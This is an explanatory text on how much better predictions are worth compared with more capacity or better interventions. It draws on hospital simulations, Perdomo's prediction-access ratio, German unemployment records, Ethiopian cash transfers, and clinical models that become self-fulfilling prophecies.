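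In the table, requesting a bed for everyone, which requires no prediction of who needs admission, cut boarding by 172 minutes. The simple rule based on expected admissions cut it by 152 minutes, or 89% of that reduction. A more accurate predictor could therefore shorten boarding by perhaps another 20 minutes at most, or prevent some of the idle time that the more aggressive policies cause. Cheng and colleagues varied the policy but kept the predictor fixed, and they left tests of more accurate predictors to later work.

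The gains persisted under less favourable conditions. When only 70% of admitted patients could use interchangeable beds, the tuned policies shortened the average time in the department by 4 to 14%, compared with 6 to 16% in the main simulation. The researchers also simulated a six-week epidemic in which arrivals in two urgency groups peaked at 37% above normal. They did not retune the policies for the surge, but they added temporary hospital beds five days after it began. Early requests still worked substantially better than current practice.

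The study simulated 1,000 years of ordinary conditions under each policy, which gave a margin of error of about two minutes for boarding time under current practice. The margin covers chance variation in the simulation, but not differences between how the simulated department and the real one behave.

### What the simulations assume about staff and treatment

The simulated clinician in the readmission study always sees patients in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest. The hospital had no such job, so the researchers had no evidence of how closely a real clinician would follow the ranking. In the Toronto simulation, staff discover a mistaken "short" label at exactly 72 hours, although real staff might notice sooner and move the patient.

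Replaying old records also assumes that patients' outcomes don't respond to the new policy. Shi and colleagues note that staff sometimes move patients out of a full intensive care unit early, so recorded stays partly reflect how crowded the unit was. A schedule that prevents crowding might lengthen some stays and use up some of the beds it appeared to save. In the emergency department simulation, each patient's class determines whether the patient goes home or is admitted, but a real doctor might admit a borderline patient more readily if a bed were available.

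The largest assumption in the readmission study is that the clinician prevents 10% of readmissions, whoever the patient is. The study cites a review of prevention programmes that found an average reduction of 18%, but its own programme was untested. On the Monday schedule, the best model would cover the clinician's cost if about 2% of readmissions were preventable, while LACE and HOSPITAL would need nearly 6%. If the true figure were 5%, programmes using either score would lose money on all three schedules. Researchers can calculate these break-even points by simulation, but they need results after deployment to find the true effect.

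## Better prediction or more capacity, 2023 to 2026

In the hospital simulations, a clinician who worked five days a week with a weak model found more readmissions than one who worked only on Mondays with a strong model. Public agencies that provide job support, tutoring or cash face the same choice on a larger scale. They can pay for better predictions of who should get help, or keep their current predictions and help more people. Since 2023, researchers have developed a way to compare these options.

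### The case for better prediction

The argument for investing in prediction comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015). *Prediction Policy Problems* argues that many policy decisions depend more on predicting an outcome than on knowing what causes it. A government considering paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. Economists had concentrated on the first kind of problem. A judge deciding whom to release before trial faces the second kind, as does an official deciding which restaurants to inspect. Machine learning is designed to make such predictions accurate.

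The main example is hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 people a year have one of these operations through Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers took the insurance claims of 98,090 patients who had surgery in 2010, trained a model on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of patients overall died, compared with 44% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk.

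They then simulated giving the riskiest patients' operations to people of about median risk who met Medicare's criteria but had not had surgery. Replacing the riskiest 1% would avert 1,984 futile operations a year and postpone about 2,900 others. Replacing the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 and redirect $158 million, but would postpone 38,533 operations for patients who would have lived. Each futile operation averted would mean postponing 3.7 others instead of 1.5, so most of the clear gain comes from the few patients ranked riskiest.

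The simulation uses doctors' actual decisions as its baseline and keeps the number of operations fixed. It therefore measures what better selection can add, but not what the same effort would achieve if Medicare paid for more operations.

### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, first released in 2023, makes that comparison. A planner can help a share $\alpha$ of a population, and people differ in how much they gain from help. The best rule is to predict each person's gain and help those with the highest predictions. Suppose the gains follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictions have a correlation of $r$ with them. The average benefit per head of the whole population is then

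$$V(\alpha,r)=\alpha\mu+r\,\sigma\,\phi(z),$$

where $z$ is the point that a share $\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve there. The first term is what the planner would achieve by choosing people at random. The second is the value of the prediction, which rises in a straight line with the correlation. Its relative value is therefore simply $r$. A model with an $R^2$ of 0.15 has a correlation of 0.39, so it obtains 39% of the value of perfect prediction.

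The prediction-access ratio is the gain from slightly more capacity divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. When it is above 1, one more percentage point of capacity brings more benefit than a rise of 0.01 in the correlation. From the formula for $V$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\mu+r\sigma z}{\sigma\,\phi(z)}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(r+\frac{\mu}{\sigma z}\right).$$

The approximation works because $\phi(z)$ is close to $\alpha z$ when capacity is small. If the spread of people's gains is also much larger than their average, the second term in the brackets is small and the ratio is roughly the correlation divided by the capacity. For example, a programme that reaches 2% of people with a predictor that explains 4% of the variance (a correlation of 0.2) has a ratio of about 0.2/0.02 = 10, or 8.5 by the exact formula if the mean is negligible. Expanding this programme is the better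 investment unless a point of capacity costs around ten times as much as a point of correlation.

The ratio grows as help becomes scarcer. When a programme reaches only 2% of people, a better predictor improves the choice of only those 2%, while each additional place gives someone the full benefit of the programme. This may seem backwards, since people often cite scarcity as a reason for careful targeting.

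### Two programmes with room for one person in ten

The term with the mean can matter more than the rest of the formula. For example, two programmes might each be able to help 10% of people. In the first, the average gain is 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly everyone benefits by a similar amount. In the second, the average gain is 1 with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the average benefit per person across the whole population.

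| Capacity and prediction | Mean 10, standard deviation 1 | Mean 1, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random choice | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10%, $R^2$ of 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| 10%, perfect prediction | 1.18 | 1.85 |
| 20%, random choice | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 20%, $R^2$ of 0.15 | 2.11 | 1.28 |

In the first programme, perfect prediction adds 0.18 to random choice, while doubling the capacity adds 1.00. With an $R^2$ of 0.15, the prediction-access ratio is 60. Dividing the correlation by the capacity would give only 3.9 because it leaves out the large average gain. Improving the help itself is also worth considering, since raising the average gain from 10 to 11 would add 0.10, more than half of what perfect prediction would add.

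In the second programme, random choice achieves very little and perfect prediction is worth 1.75. With an $R^2$ of 0.15, the ratio is 3.4, so a small increase in capacity still adds more than an equal increase in correlation. A perfect model would nevertheless add 1.08, while doubling the capacity would add only 0.50, because the perfect model raises correlation by 61 points and doubling raises capacity by only 10. A planner can therefore use the ratio to choose the next small step, but not to rank two large projects of different sizes.

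Perdomo also analyses yes/no outcomes, such as whether a student graduates because of tutoring. For these, the ratio rises even faster as capacity shrinks. Suppose a tenth of the population would benefit, the predictor explains half the variance in the underlying score that determines who does, and the programme has room for one person in a thousand. About 93% of the people selected will benefit. Perfect prediction could raise that to 100%, but doubling the capacity would nearly double the number who benefit. Perdomo concludes that such a programme should expand until its capacity is close to the share of people who would benefit, and only then focus on improving prediction. When gains vary continuously, as in the two programmes above, capacity and correlation should grow together.

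Perdomo states three limits on these results. First, they apply only where help rarely does harm. The second programme in the table is a borderline case, because 46% of people would be worse off with help. If the average gain were negative, as it can be for invasive medical tests, adding places at random would make things worse, and prediction would be valuable partly for keeping people out. Second, the planner must know what each improvement costs. Third, the statistical model must be correct and the planner must be able to predict how much each person gains from help. Many agencies predict only who is at risk, and the people at highest risk aren't always those who benefit most from help.

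### Finding the worst-off

Some programmes aim to reach the people in greatest need, even if others would gain as much from the same help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, analyse an agency that can screen a share $\alpha$ of the population and wants to find the worst-off share $\beta$. They define the system's value as the share of the worst-off group that it screens. If outcomes and prediction errors are normally distributed, this is

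$$V(\alpha,\beta,R^2)=\frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\,\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\,\sqrt{R^2}\big)}{\beta},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a share $\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution lies, and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation $\sqrt{R^2}$ are both below the given points. In words, the numerator is the share of the population that both belongs to the worst-off group and has predictions low enough for the agency to screen them.

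Even a perfect predictor can't find more than $\alpha/\beta$ of the group. An agency that can screen 5% of people and wants to find the worst-off 20% will find at most a quarter of them. The formula gives the following shares for a target group of 20%:

| Capacity | Random choice | $R^2$ of 0.15 | $R^2$ of 0.30 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
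| 20% | 20% | 37% | 46% | 100% |

An agency with capacity for 5% of the population and an $R^2$ of 0.15 finds 12% of the group. Doubling its $R^2$ would raise this to 16%, and doubling its capacity would raise it to 22%. With perfect prediction and its original capacity, the agency would find 25%.

The definition of value favours capacity in one respect because, unlike net benefit, it counts no harm from screening someone who turns out not to need help. An agency that screened everyone would score 100% without any predictor. The only reason not to screen more people is the cost of screening, which the planner has to account for separately.

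### Why the first and last improvements bring the most

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". They prove that small improvements in $R^2$ bring the largest gains when $R^2$ is close to zero, or when it is close to 1 and capacity equals the size of the target group. The next table applies their formula to an agency that can screen 20% of people and wants to find the worst-off 20%. It shows gains in the share of that group found, in percentage points.

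| Starting $R^2$ | Gain from raising $R^2$ by 0.01 | Gain from one more point of capacity | Prediction-access ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 0.37 |

The share of the group found rises steeply at first partly because it is plotted against $R^2$. It rises at a finite rate with the correlation, but an $R^2$ of 0.01 is already a correlation of 0.1, so the first hundredth of $R^2$ covers a tenth of the correlation scale. When $R^2$ is close to 1, the predictor misses people near the cut-off, and the share it misses is roughly proportional to the typical size of its errors, which shrinks with the square root of $1-R^2$. Raising $R^2$ from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore removes about two thirds of the misses, and raising it from 0.99 to 1 removes the rest.

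The steep final rise depends on capacity matching need. If the agency can screen only 5%, the people it picks are far from the 20% cut-off, and errors near the cut-off hardly matter. A predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.90 then finds 24.9% of the group out of a possible 25%, so nearly all further progress has to come from more capacity.

The steep start is consistent with Radner and Stiglitz, because their flat start occurs only when a single action is best without a prediction. An agency that can't tell people apart has no single best action, since every choice of whom to screen is equally good in expectation.

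Agencies rarely start from random choice, though. In Germany, caseworkers currently judge which jobseekers need support. If their judgement is as good as a predictor with an $R^2$ of, say, 0.05, the agency already has the gains from the steep first part of the curve, and a new model has to justify its cost with gains on the flatter part.

The middle of the table is relevant to most agencies. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal increase in $R^2$ when $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group makes up 3 to 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than the group. When capacity is much smaller than the group, the ratio of the first gain to the second can become very large.

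Prices can reverse the decision. Suppose an agency registers a million jobseekers a year and each screening costs €50. Raising capacity by one percentage point, or 10,000 screenings, then costs €500,000. With the ratio of 2.2 in the second row of the table, the agency should pay up to about €230,000 to raise $R^2$ by 0.01. If the improvement costs more, it should spend the money on screening instead.

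An agency ten times as large would pay ten times as much for the point of capacity, so it could justify spending ten times as much on the same gain in $R^2$. If the gain comes from better software, which costs about the same for any number of users, prediction becomes the better investment as the agency grows. If it comes from interviewing every jobseeker for longer, the cost of prediction grows with the population, as the cost of capacity does. Perdomo expects most social programmes to resemble the interview case, because large agencies usually have plenty of records but lack the right information about each person.

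### German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the theory on German administrative records of 553,980 unemployment spells among 274,515 people. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a newly registered jobseeker would stay unemployed, and tested it on spells from 2015. The gap between the years mattered because an office in 2015 could have trained a model only on spells whose outcomes it already knew. Their model, built with the machine learning method CatBoost, had an $R^2$ of 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

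About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany. Screening 10% of jobseekers with the model found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. Random screening would have found 10% and 25%, and perfect prediction 67% and 100%. The model's relative value was therefore 0.32 at the lower capacity and 0.41 at the higher one.

The researchers also found that, to reach at least three quarters of the target group, an office must screen a share of the population about 25 percentage points larger than the group itself, whatever the group's size. For long-term unemployment, that means screening about 40% of jobseekers. The office would need to screen only 11% with a perfect predictor and 75% with random choice. The model therefore reduces the share screened by 35 percentage points compared with random choice, out of a possible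 64.

They then compared a rise of 0.1 in $R^2$ with 10 more points of capacity. They simulated the better model by shrinking the real model's errors. When they started from the real model, extra capacity helped more, and this held well beyond very small programmes. When they started from random choice, better prediction helped more if the office could screen at least 10% of people, and extra capacity helped more below that level.

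At an $R^2$ of 0.9, adding capacity was a much better choice than improving the prediction until capacity matched the size of the group. Beyond that point, neither improvement added much. The steep final part of the theoretical curve covers such a narrow range that steps of this size mostly skip it.

A decision tree with four levels of questions did almost as well as CatBoost, a more complex model. The tree's $R^2$ was 5% lower, and it found 1 to 8% fewer of the worst-off, depending on capacity. It fits on one sheet of paper, and caseworkers can follow how it reaches a prediction. An office could adopt the tree and make up the difference by screening somewhat more people. If running CatBoost costs more than those extra screenings, the tree is the better choice. CatBoost was better at telling very long spells from merely long ones, so an office that wants to find only the most extreme cases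 may still prefer it.

### Targeting groups instead of individuals

An agency can also send help to the neighbourhoods or schools with the greatest need, without making individual predictions. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches. In the paper's model, everyone who is badly off gains the same amount from help, and people who are doing well gain less. Individual predictions use up part of the agency's fixed budget, while the average need in each group is known for free.

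In the simplest version, the share of people who don't need help varies evenly across groups, from $(1-g)\bar\rho$ to $(1+g)\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average share and $g$ measures inequality between groups. The agency helps everyone in the neediest groups until the money runs out. If the budget covers a share $b$ of the cost of helping everyone, and perfect individual predictions would take a share $p$ of the budget, the fraction of the maximum benefit that each approach achieves is

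$$\text{groups: at least } 1-\bar\rho+g\bar\rho\,(1-b),\qquad\qquad \text{individuals: at most } 1-p.$$

Suppose 30% of people don't need help and the budget covers a quarter of the population. With high inequality ($g$ = 0.8), the share who don't need help ranges from 6% in the neediest group to 54% in the best-off one. Targeting groups then achieves at least 88% of the maximum, so it is the better choice if individual predictions cost more than 12% of the budget. With low inequality ($g$ = 0.2), it achieves at least 74.5%, and individual predictions may be worth buying if they cost up to about a quarter of the budget.

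A larger budget weakens the case for group targeting because the agency has to move on to less needy groups and because a fixed price for prediction becomes a smaller share of its spending. In the high-inequality example, doubling the budget lowers the guaranteed result of group targeting from 88% to 82%.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with American school districts, using household income as a measure of need. They assume that predictions cost 20% of the budget and that there is enough money to treat half the districts. Targeting districts did better than individual prediction in the Los Angeles area and New York, but worse in Utah. Inequality between the chosen New York districts was almost twice as high as in Los Angeles and four times as high as in Utah.

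Two assumptions help group targeting in these examples. The first is the 20% price of prediction, which is assumed rather than observed and could be far lower where the records already exist. The second is that school officials can leave out the best-off 30% of students in each district with almost no mistakes and at no cost. Picking out those students is itself a kind of individual prediction, even if it relies on a head teacher's knowledge instead of a model.

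The "only if" in the title is about dominance, which in this paper requires one approach to do at least as well as the other for every set of groups under consideration. Individual prediction often fails that test, but it can still be better for a particular city or school system. Early warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without individual predictions. In *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), however, individual outreach to prevent evictions did substantially better than neighbourhood targeting.

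A group average is also a prediction that gives everyone in the group the same score. It works well when need differs mainly between groups, but badly when most of the difference is within them. It also usually takes less data to learn, because individual variation averages out. The practical choice is therefore between a coarse predictor that needs little data and a finer one that needs more.

In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) extend the model to agencies that must pay for data and protect privacy. They find that group targeting is more efficient than individual targeting when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. Because receiving aid for the poor reveals that someone is poor, they also required differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output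 can reveal about any one person. Contrary to their expectation, the strictness of that limit had little effect on which approach was better, because the losses from privacy protection became negligible in large populations.

### Waiting for better predictions

Agencies can predict more accurately who needs help by observing people for longer, but some people will lose their homes or jobs in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that individual predictions can improve over time while the ranking of the people who remain gets worse, and that the agency may then achieve less by waiting.

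Suppose 10 of 100 tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction in the next month, and the others are safe. The agency can't yet tell them apart, but after a month it will know exactly who is at risk. If it can help 10 people, then on average choosing at random now would reach one high-risk tenant, while waiting would reach the five still in their homes. If it can help 60, acting now would reach six and waiting would still reach only five. If the monthly risk were 95%, acting now would be better even when the agency can help only 10 people, because only one high-risk tenant in twenty would remain after a month.

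The general results depend on the same two factors, with high inequality in risk and large budgets both favouring earlier action. An agency may not be able to tell which situation it is in. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) found in *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* that populations with different best dates for acting can produce identical early observations, however many people the agency observes.

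### Cash transfers in Ethiopia

These models use normal distributions to keep the mathematics manageable, but real programmes have their own data, aims and prices. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) calculate the benefit directly from a programme's data for many combinations of capacity, information and amount of help, and call the result a welfare surface. The planner then adds the cost of each combination and looks for the best one within the budget. At that point, the prediction-access ratio equals the corresponding ratio of costs, unless prediction or capacity is already at its limit. If the ratios differed, the planner could get more benefit for the same money by moving some of it between prediction and capacity.

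The first case is a hypothetical cash transfer programme in Ethiopia, simulated with 2015 survey data from 4,694 households. Officials can't observe poverty directly, so they ask households about things like their roof, whether they have a radio and how many children they have, and a model uses the answers to estimate consumption. Each survey costs about $13 and each transfer is $100 a year, both adjusted for local prices. Households that aren't surveyed are assigned the population average. The planner can improve prediction by surveying more households, which extends the model to more people but doesn't make it more accurate for each one.

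The researchers first counted how many of the households below the poverty line, about a third of all households, received a transfer. Raising capacity by one percentage point increased that number far more than raising survey coverage by one point. But a transfer costs almost eight times as much as a survey, so the two gave roughly the same gain per dollar. A typical programme, which surveys 20% of households and gives transfers to 5%, had about the right balance. For every 100 households in the country, it spends $260 on surveys and $500 on transfers. As the budget grows, the planner should expand both together.

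The answer changed when they measured benefit differently. Counting poor households treats a transfer to someone just below the poverty line as equal to one for someone with almost nothing. Development economists often use a formula in which a transfer of $b$ to a household consuming $w$ is worth

$$\frac{(w+b)^{1-\rho}-w^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ = 3, the value used in the study, $100 for a household consuming $600 a year counts about seven times as much as $100 for one consuming $1,200, so finding the very poorest matters much more. At this value, better information brought more benefit than extra capacity over much of the surface, and the typical programme was spending too little on surveys. A new programme should put much of its early budget into data.

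The two calculations used the same households, model and prices, and differed only in the definition of benefit. Planners often choose that definition without thinking much about what it implies for their budget.

The size of the transfer also matters. With survey coverage fixed at 20%, the typical programme could do more good by giving larger sums to fewer households. As the budget grew, the best plan switched abruptly from large transfers for a few households to smaller transfers for many. This abrupt switch disappeared when the planner could also change how many households to survey, so a recommendation can depend on which options the analyst includes.

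### Which information German job centres need

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues also returned to German jobseekers, with a newer sample of records and a more realistic way to improve the model. They added information one group at a time, rather than shrinking the model's errors evenly, and at each step chose the group that brought the largest gain. The five groups were personal characteristics, status just before registering as unemployed, the last job, employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency.

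Most of the gain came from data on past dealings with the agency, such as earlier unemployment and benefit claims. The other four groups of data added comparatively little. This fits the steep start of the theoretical curve and shows which data an office would do best to obtain first. A simple rule based on that history might be enough.

The researchers had no real figures for the cost of linking records, so they assumed that each group costs as much as five more points of capacity. At that price, an office with little capacity should still buy the most informative data early, because otherwise it would choose people almost at random. After that, it should spend mainly on helping more jobseekers. Interviews or questionnaires might provide information that the records lack, and the office could test its value in the same way after collecting some.

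## Whether the computed value appears in practice, 2020 to 2026

Nearly all the values so far come from formulas, past records or simulations. These values may not appear once people use the prediction, because the calculations assume that the action works on the people flagged, that staff act on the flags, and that the baseline matches what would have happened without the prediction.

Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients who will deteriorate without treatment. If staff always responded, treatment always worked, and none of the patients would have been treated without the model, the flags would prevent 100 deteriorations. Now suppose staff respond to half the flags, would have treated 30 of those 50 patients anyway, and treatment works for one in five. With the same accuracy, the model then brings treatment to 20 more patients and prevents four deteriorations.

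### True positives and prevented outcomes

Hospital researchers often test a model by counting how many past patients it would have flagged before a bad outcome. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, point out that this count of true positives is only an upper limit on the outcomes an alert could prevent. If treatment multiplies every patient's risk by the same factor $\rho$, the expected reduction is

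$$\text{outcomes prevented}=(1-\rho)\times\text{true positives}.$$

If treatment halves the risk, treating the 100 true positives found by one model prevents 50 outcomes, and treating the 80 found by another prevents 40. The first model is better for any effective treatment, even if the size of the treatment effect, $\rho$, is unknown.

This ranking can be wrong if treatment works better for some patients than for others. Suppose 200 patients will deteriorate without treatment. Half of them are too ill to benefit, and treatment would prevent deterioration in 50 of the other 100. One model flags the 100 who can't benefit and another flags the 100 who might. Both have a hit rate of 50%, but treating the flagged patients prevents 50 deteriorations with the second model and none with the first. If the models have equally many false positives, their net benefit is also the same, because net benefit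 gives every true positive the same weight.

Models that update their predictions during a hospital stay are even harder to evaluate. Schuler and his co-authors describe a system that calculates every hour whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. If it gives an alert 14 hours before a patient deteriorates, an evaluation that checks each hour separately counts the alert as a false positive, although it could have led to treatment that saved the patient. Treatment would also change the patient's later readings, so old records can't show which alerts would have followed. Counting only each patient's first alert gives a valid upper limit on preventable outcomes. It also gives the right number of alerts if staff would ignore the later ones.

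### Accurate models that make care worse

A model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model uses tumour growth rate to make this prediction, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

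The following hypothetical figures show the problem for 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| Tumour | Alive after six months with radiotherapy | Alive after six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |

The centre used to treat everyone, so 100 of the 200 patients survived, and the model correctly learned survival rates of 40% for fast-growing tumours and 60% for the others. When the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, only 80 patients survive. The area under the model's ROC curve still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

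A useful model can appear to get worse. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's area under the curve falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If developers retrain the model on the new records, it will predict a 15% risk for the high-risk group. Doctors who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20% would stop treating the patients the drug was helping.

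Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. A change in the area under the curve then shows whether the model helped, but only if we also know the old policy and which group now gets treatment.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the area rises | If the area falls |
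|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcome it predicts, and they conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That conclusion is too strong when treatment has side effects. If the cancer centre stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival and calibration would stay the same, but 100 patients would avoid unnecessary radiotherapy.

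### Choosing between several actions

The grower in the frost example faces one threat and has one remedy, so a frost forecast is enough to decide what to do. Other bad outcomes have several possible causes that need different remedies. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a perfect prediction of the outcome can be worthless in such cases.

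Suppose a college wants to stop students from dropping out. A student stays only if they know the required mathematics and can afford to study. Half the students lack the mathematics and half lack the money, independently of each other. The college can give each student either tutoring, which always fixes the first problem, or financial aid, which always fixes the second. Either one costs 0.4 times the benefit of keeping a student. The table gives the net gain per 1,000 students, counting the benefit of keeping one student as 1.

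| What the college knows | Best policy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | Help no one | 0 |
| Exactly who will drop out | Help no one | 0 |
| Who lacks the mathematics | Tutor them and give everyone else financial aid | 100 |
| Who lacks only the money | Give them financial aid | 150 |

A perfect prediction identifies the 750 students who will drop out, but not what each of them needs. Of the 750, 250 need tutoring, 250 need money and 250 need both. Tutoring all of them would keep 250 students, but would cost as much as the benefit of keeping 300. Either kind of help works for only a third of the students flagged, so the prediction becomes worthless once helping a student costs more than a third of the benefit of keeping one. A mathematics test predicts dropout much less accurately but is worth more because it shows which kind of help to give.

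Liu and colleagues prove that predicting the outcome can be the most valuable measurement only if a single action is decisive. Their model assumes that the college knows how the causes produce the outcome. A real college would have to estimate this, which would reduce the value of the test too.

### Models of what each action would do

Calculating a prediction's value requires the expected outcome of every available action. The cancer centre's records don't include outcomes without radiotherapy, because every patient in them had it. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) recommends models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment. Such a model would show that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for slow-growing ones. Doctors could then give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing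 tumours. Compared with treating everyone, this would halve the number of treatments without reducing the number of survivors.

To build such a model, researchers need records of similar patients who had different treatments. Either the treatments must have been assigned at random, or the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. For example, older lung cancer patients are less likely to have surgery and tend to die sooner, so a comparison that ignores age makes surgery look better than it is. A genetic marker that the doctors didn't know about can't bias the comparison in this way, because it didn't influence their choices.

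Randomised trials satisfy this requirement, but most are too small to support predictions based on many patient characteristics. Hospital records cover more people but may omit relevant influences. Methods for dealing with missing influences rely on further assumptions, so they may reduce the resulting bias without removing it.

Researchers can also use an existing trial to test a rule for choosing treatments. Suppose they ran a radiotherapy trial on 200 patients with each kind of tumour, treated a random half of each group, and found the survival rates in the table. To test the rule "treat only slow-growing tumours", they look at the 200 patients whose treatment happened to match it, of whom 80 survived. For "treat only fast-growing tumours", 100 of the 200 matching patients survived.

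This comparison shows what would happen if doctors always followed the rule. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out what happens when doctors are free to ignore it. The trial gives the model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and compares their patients with those of the other groups. They accept that if such a trial is cheap, building an ordinary outcome model and testing it may be enough. The college could likewise try out its dropout predictions without first learning all the causes.

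### How people respond to predictions

The cost-loss model assumes that users follow every warning worth following, no matter how many false alarms they have had. Roulston and Smith drop this assumption in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimate that responding to the boy's cry costs the villagers $60 in working time, while a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even if most warnings are false, but in the fable they stop responding after two or three false alarms.

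In the simplest version of the model, the share of warnings that people act on equals the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. If the forecaster warns whenever the chance is at least 10%, people act on 10% of warnings. The table applies this to 1,000 days, with forecast probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a loss of 1 and a protection cost of 0.1.

| Compliance | Warning threshold | Saving compared with never protecting |
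|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 405 |
| Equal to the threshold | 10% | 41 |
| Equal to the threshold | 59%, the best choice | 168 |

As protection gets cheaper relative to the loss, the best threshold approaches $1/\sqrt3$, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% threshold that Britain's severe weather service used for early warnings, a threshold that would otherwise look too high.

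The event occurs on half of all days, so protecting every day would save 400 without any forecast. The savings in the table apply only to people who won't protect themselves without a warning they believe.

Raising the threshold helps less when events are rare. Users who dislike false alarms respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can seldom issue for rare events. In such cases the best threshold reduced expenses by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith assumed a particular relationship between false alarms and compliance, and they say the real one is poorly understood.

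Users also have to learn how good a forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) models users who learn this by trial and error instead of knowing the forecast's record. These users get a lower relative value than the cost-loss model predicts. The shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill.

In the original frost example, a forecast that is right 80% of the time saves the grower 0.28 a night on average compared with always protecting. But a grower who tries it for 30 nights has nearly a one in five chance of ending up worse off, usually because of two or three missed frosts. A grower who is misled by such a month and stops using the forecast loses its long-run value.

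Professionals may also ignore predictions for their own reasons. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an argument that building social preferences into a prediction can backfire if the officials who make the final decisions disagree with those preferences.

### What different study designs can identify

Studies of predictions in use have to estimate what would have happened without them. The designs differ in how they do this.

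| Design | Substitute for the missing baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same place at an earlier time | Other things changed as well |
| Difference-in-differences | The change over time in places without the prediction | The two groups would have changed differently anyway |
| Cut-off comparison | People whose scores put them just on the other side of a threshold | Few people are close to it, and the effect may differ elsewhere |
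| Cluster-randomised trial | Randomly chosen groups without the prediction | There may be few groups, and staff may share what they learn |

A before-and-after study in *NEJM AI* (July 2026) examined eleven New Jersey hospitals that had adopted the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk of serious decline every 15 minutes. The death rate among the study's 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, says the index contributed to the reduction.

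Based on the two death rates, the odds of death fell by 24%. After the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, the reduction was 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences in the patients. New treatments, staffing changes or differences in risk that the adjustment missed could account for some of the rest.

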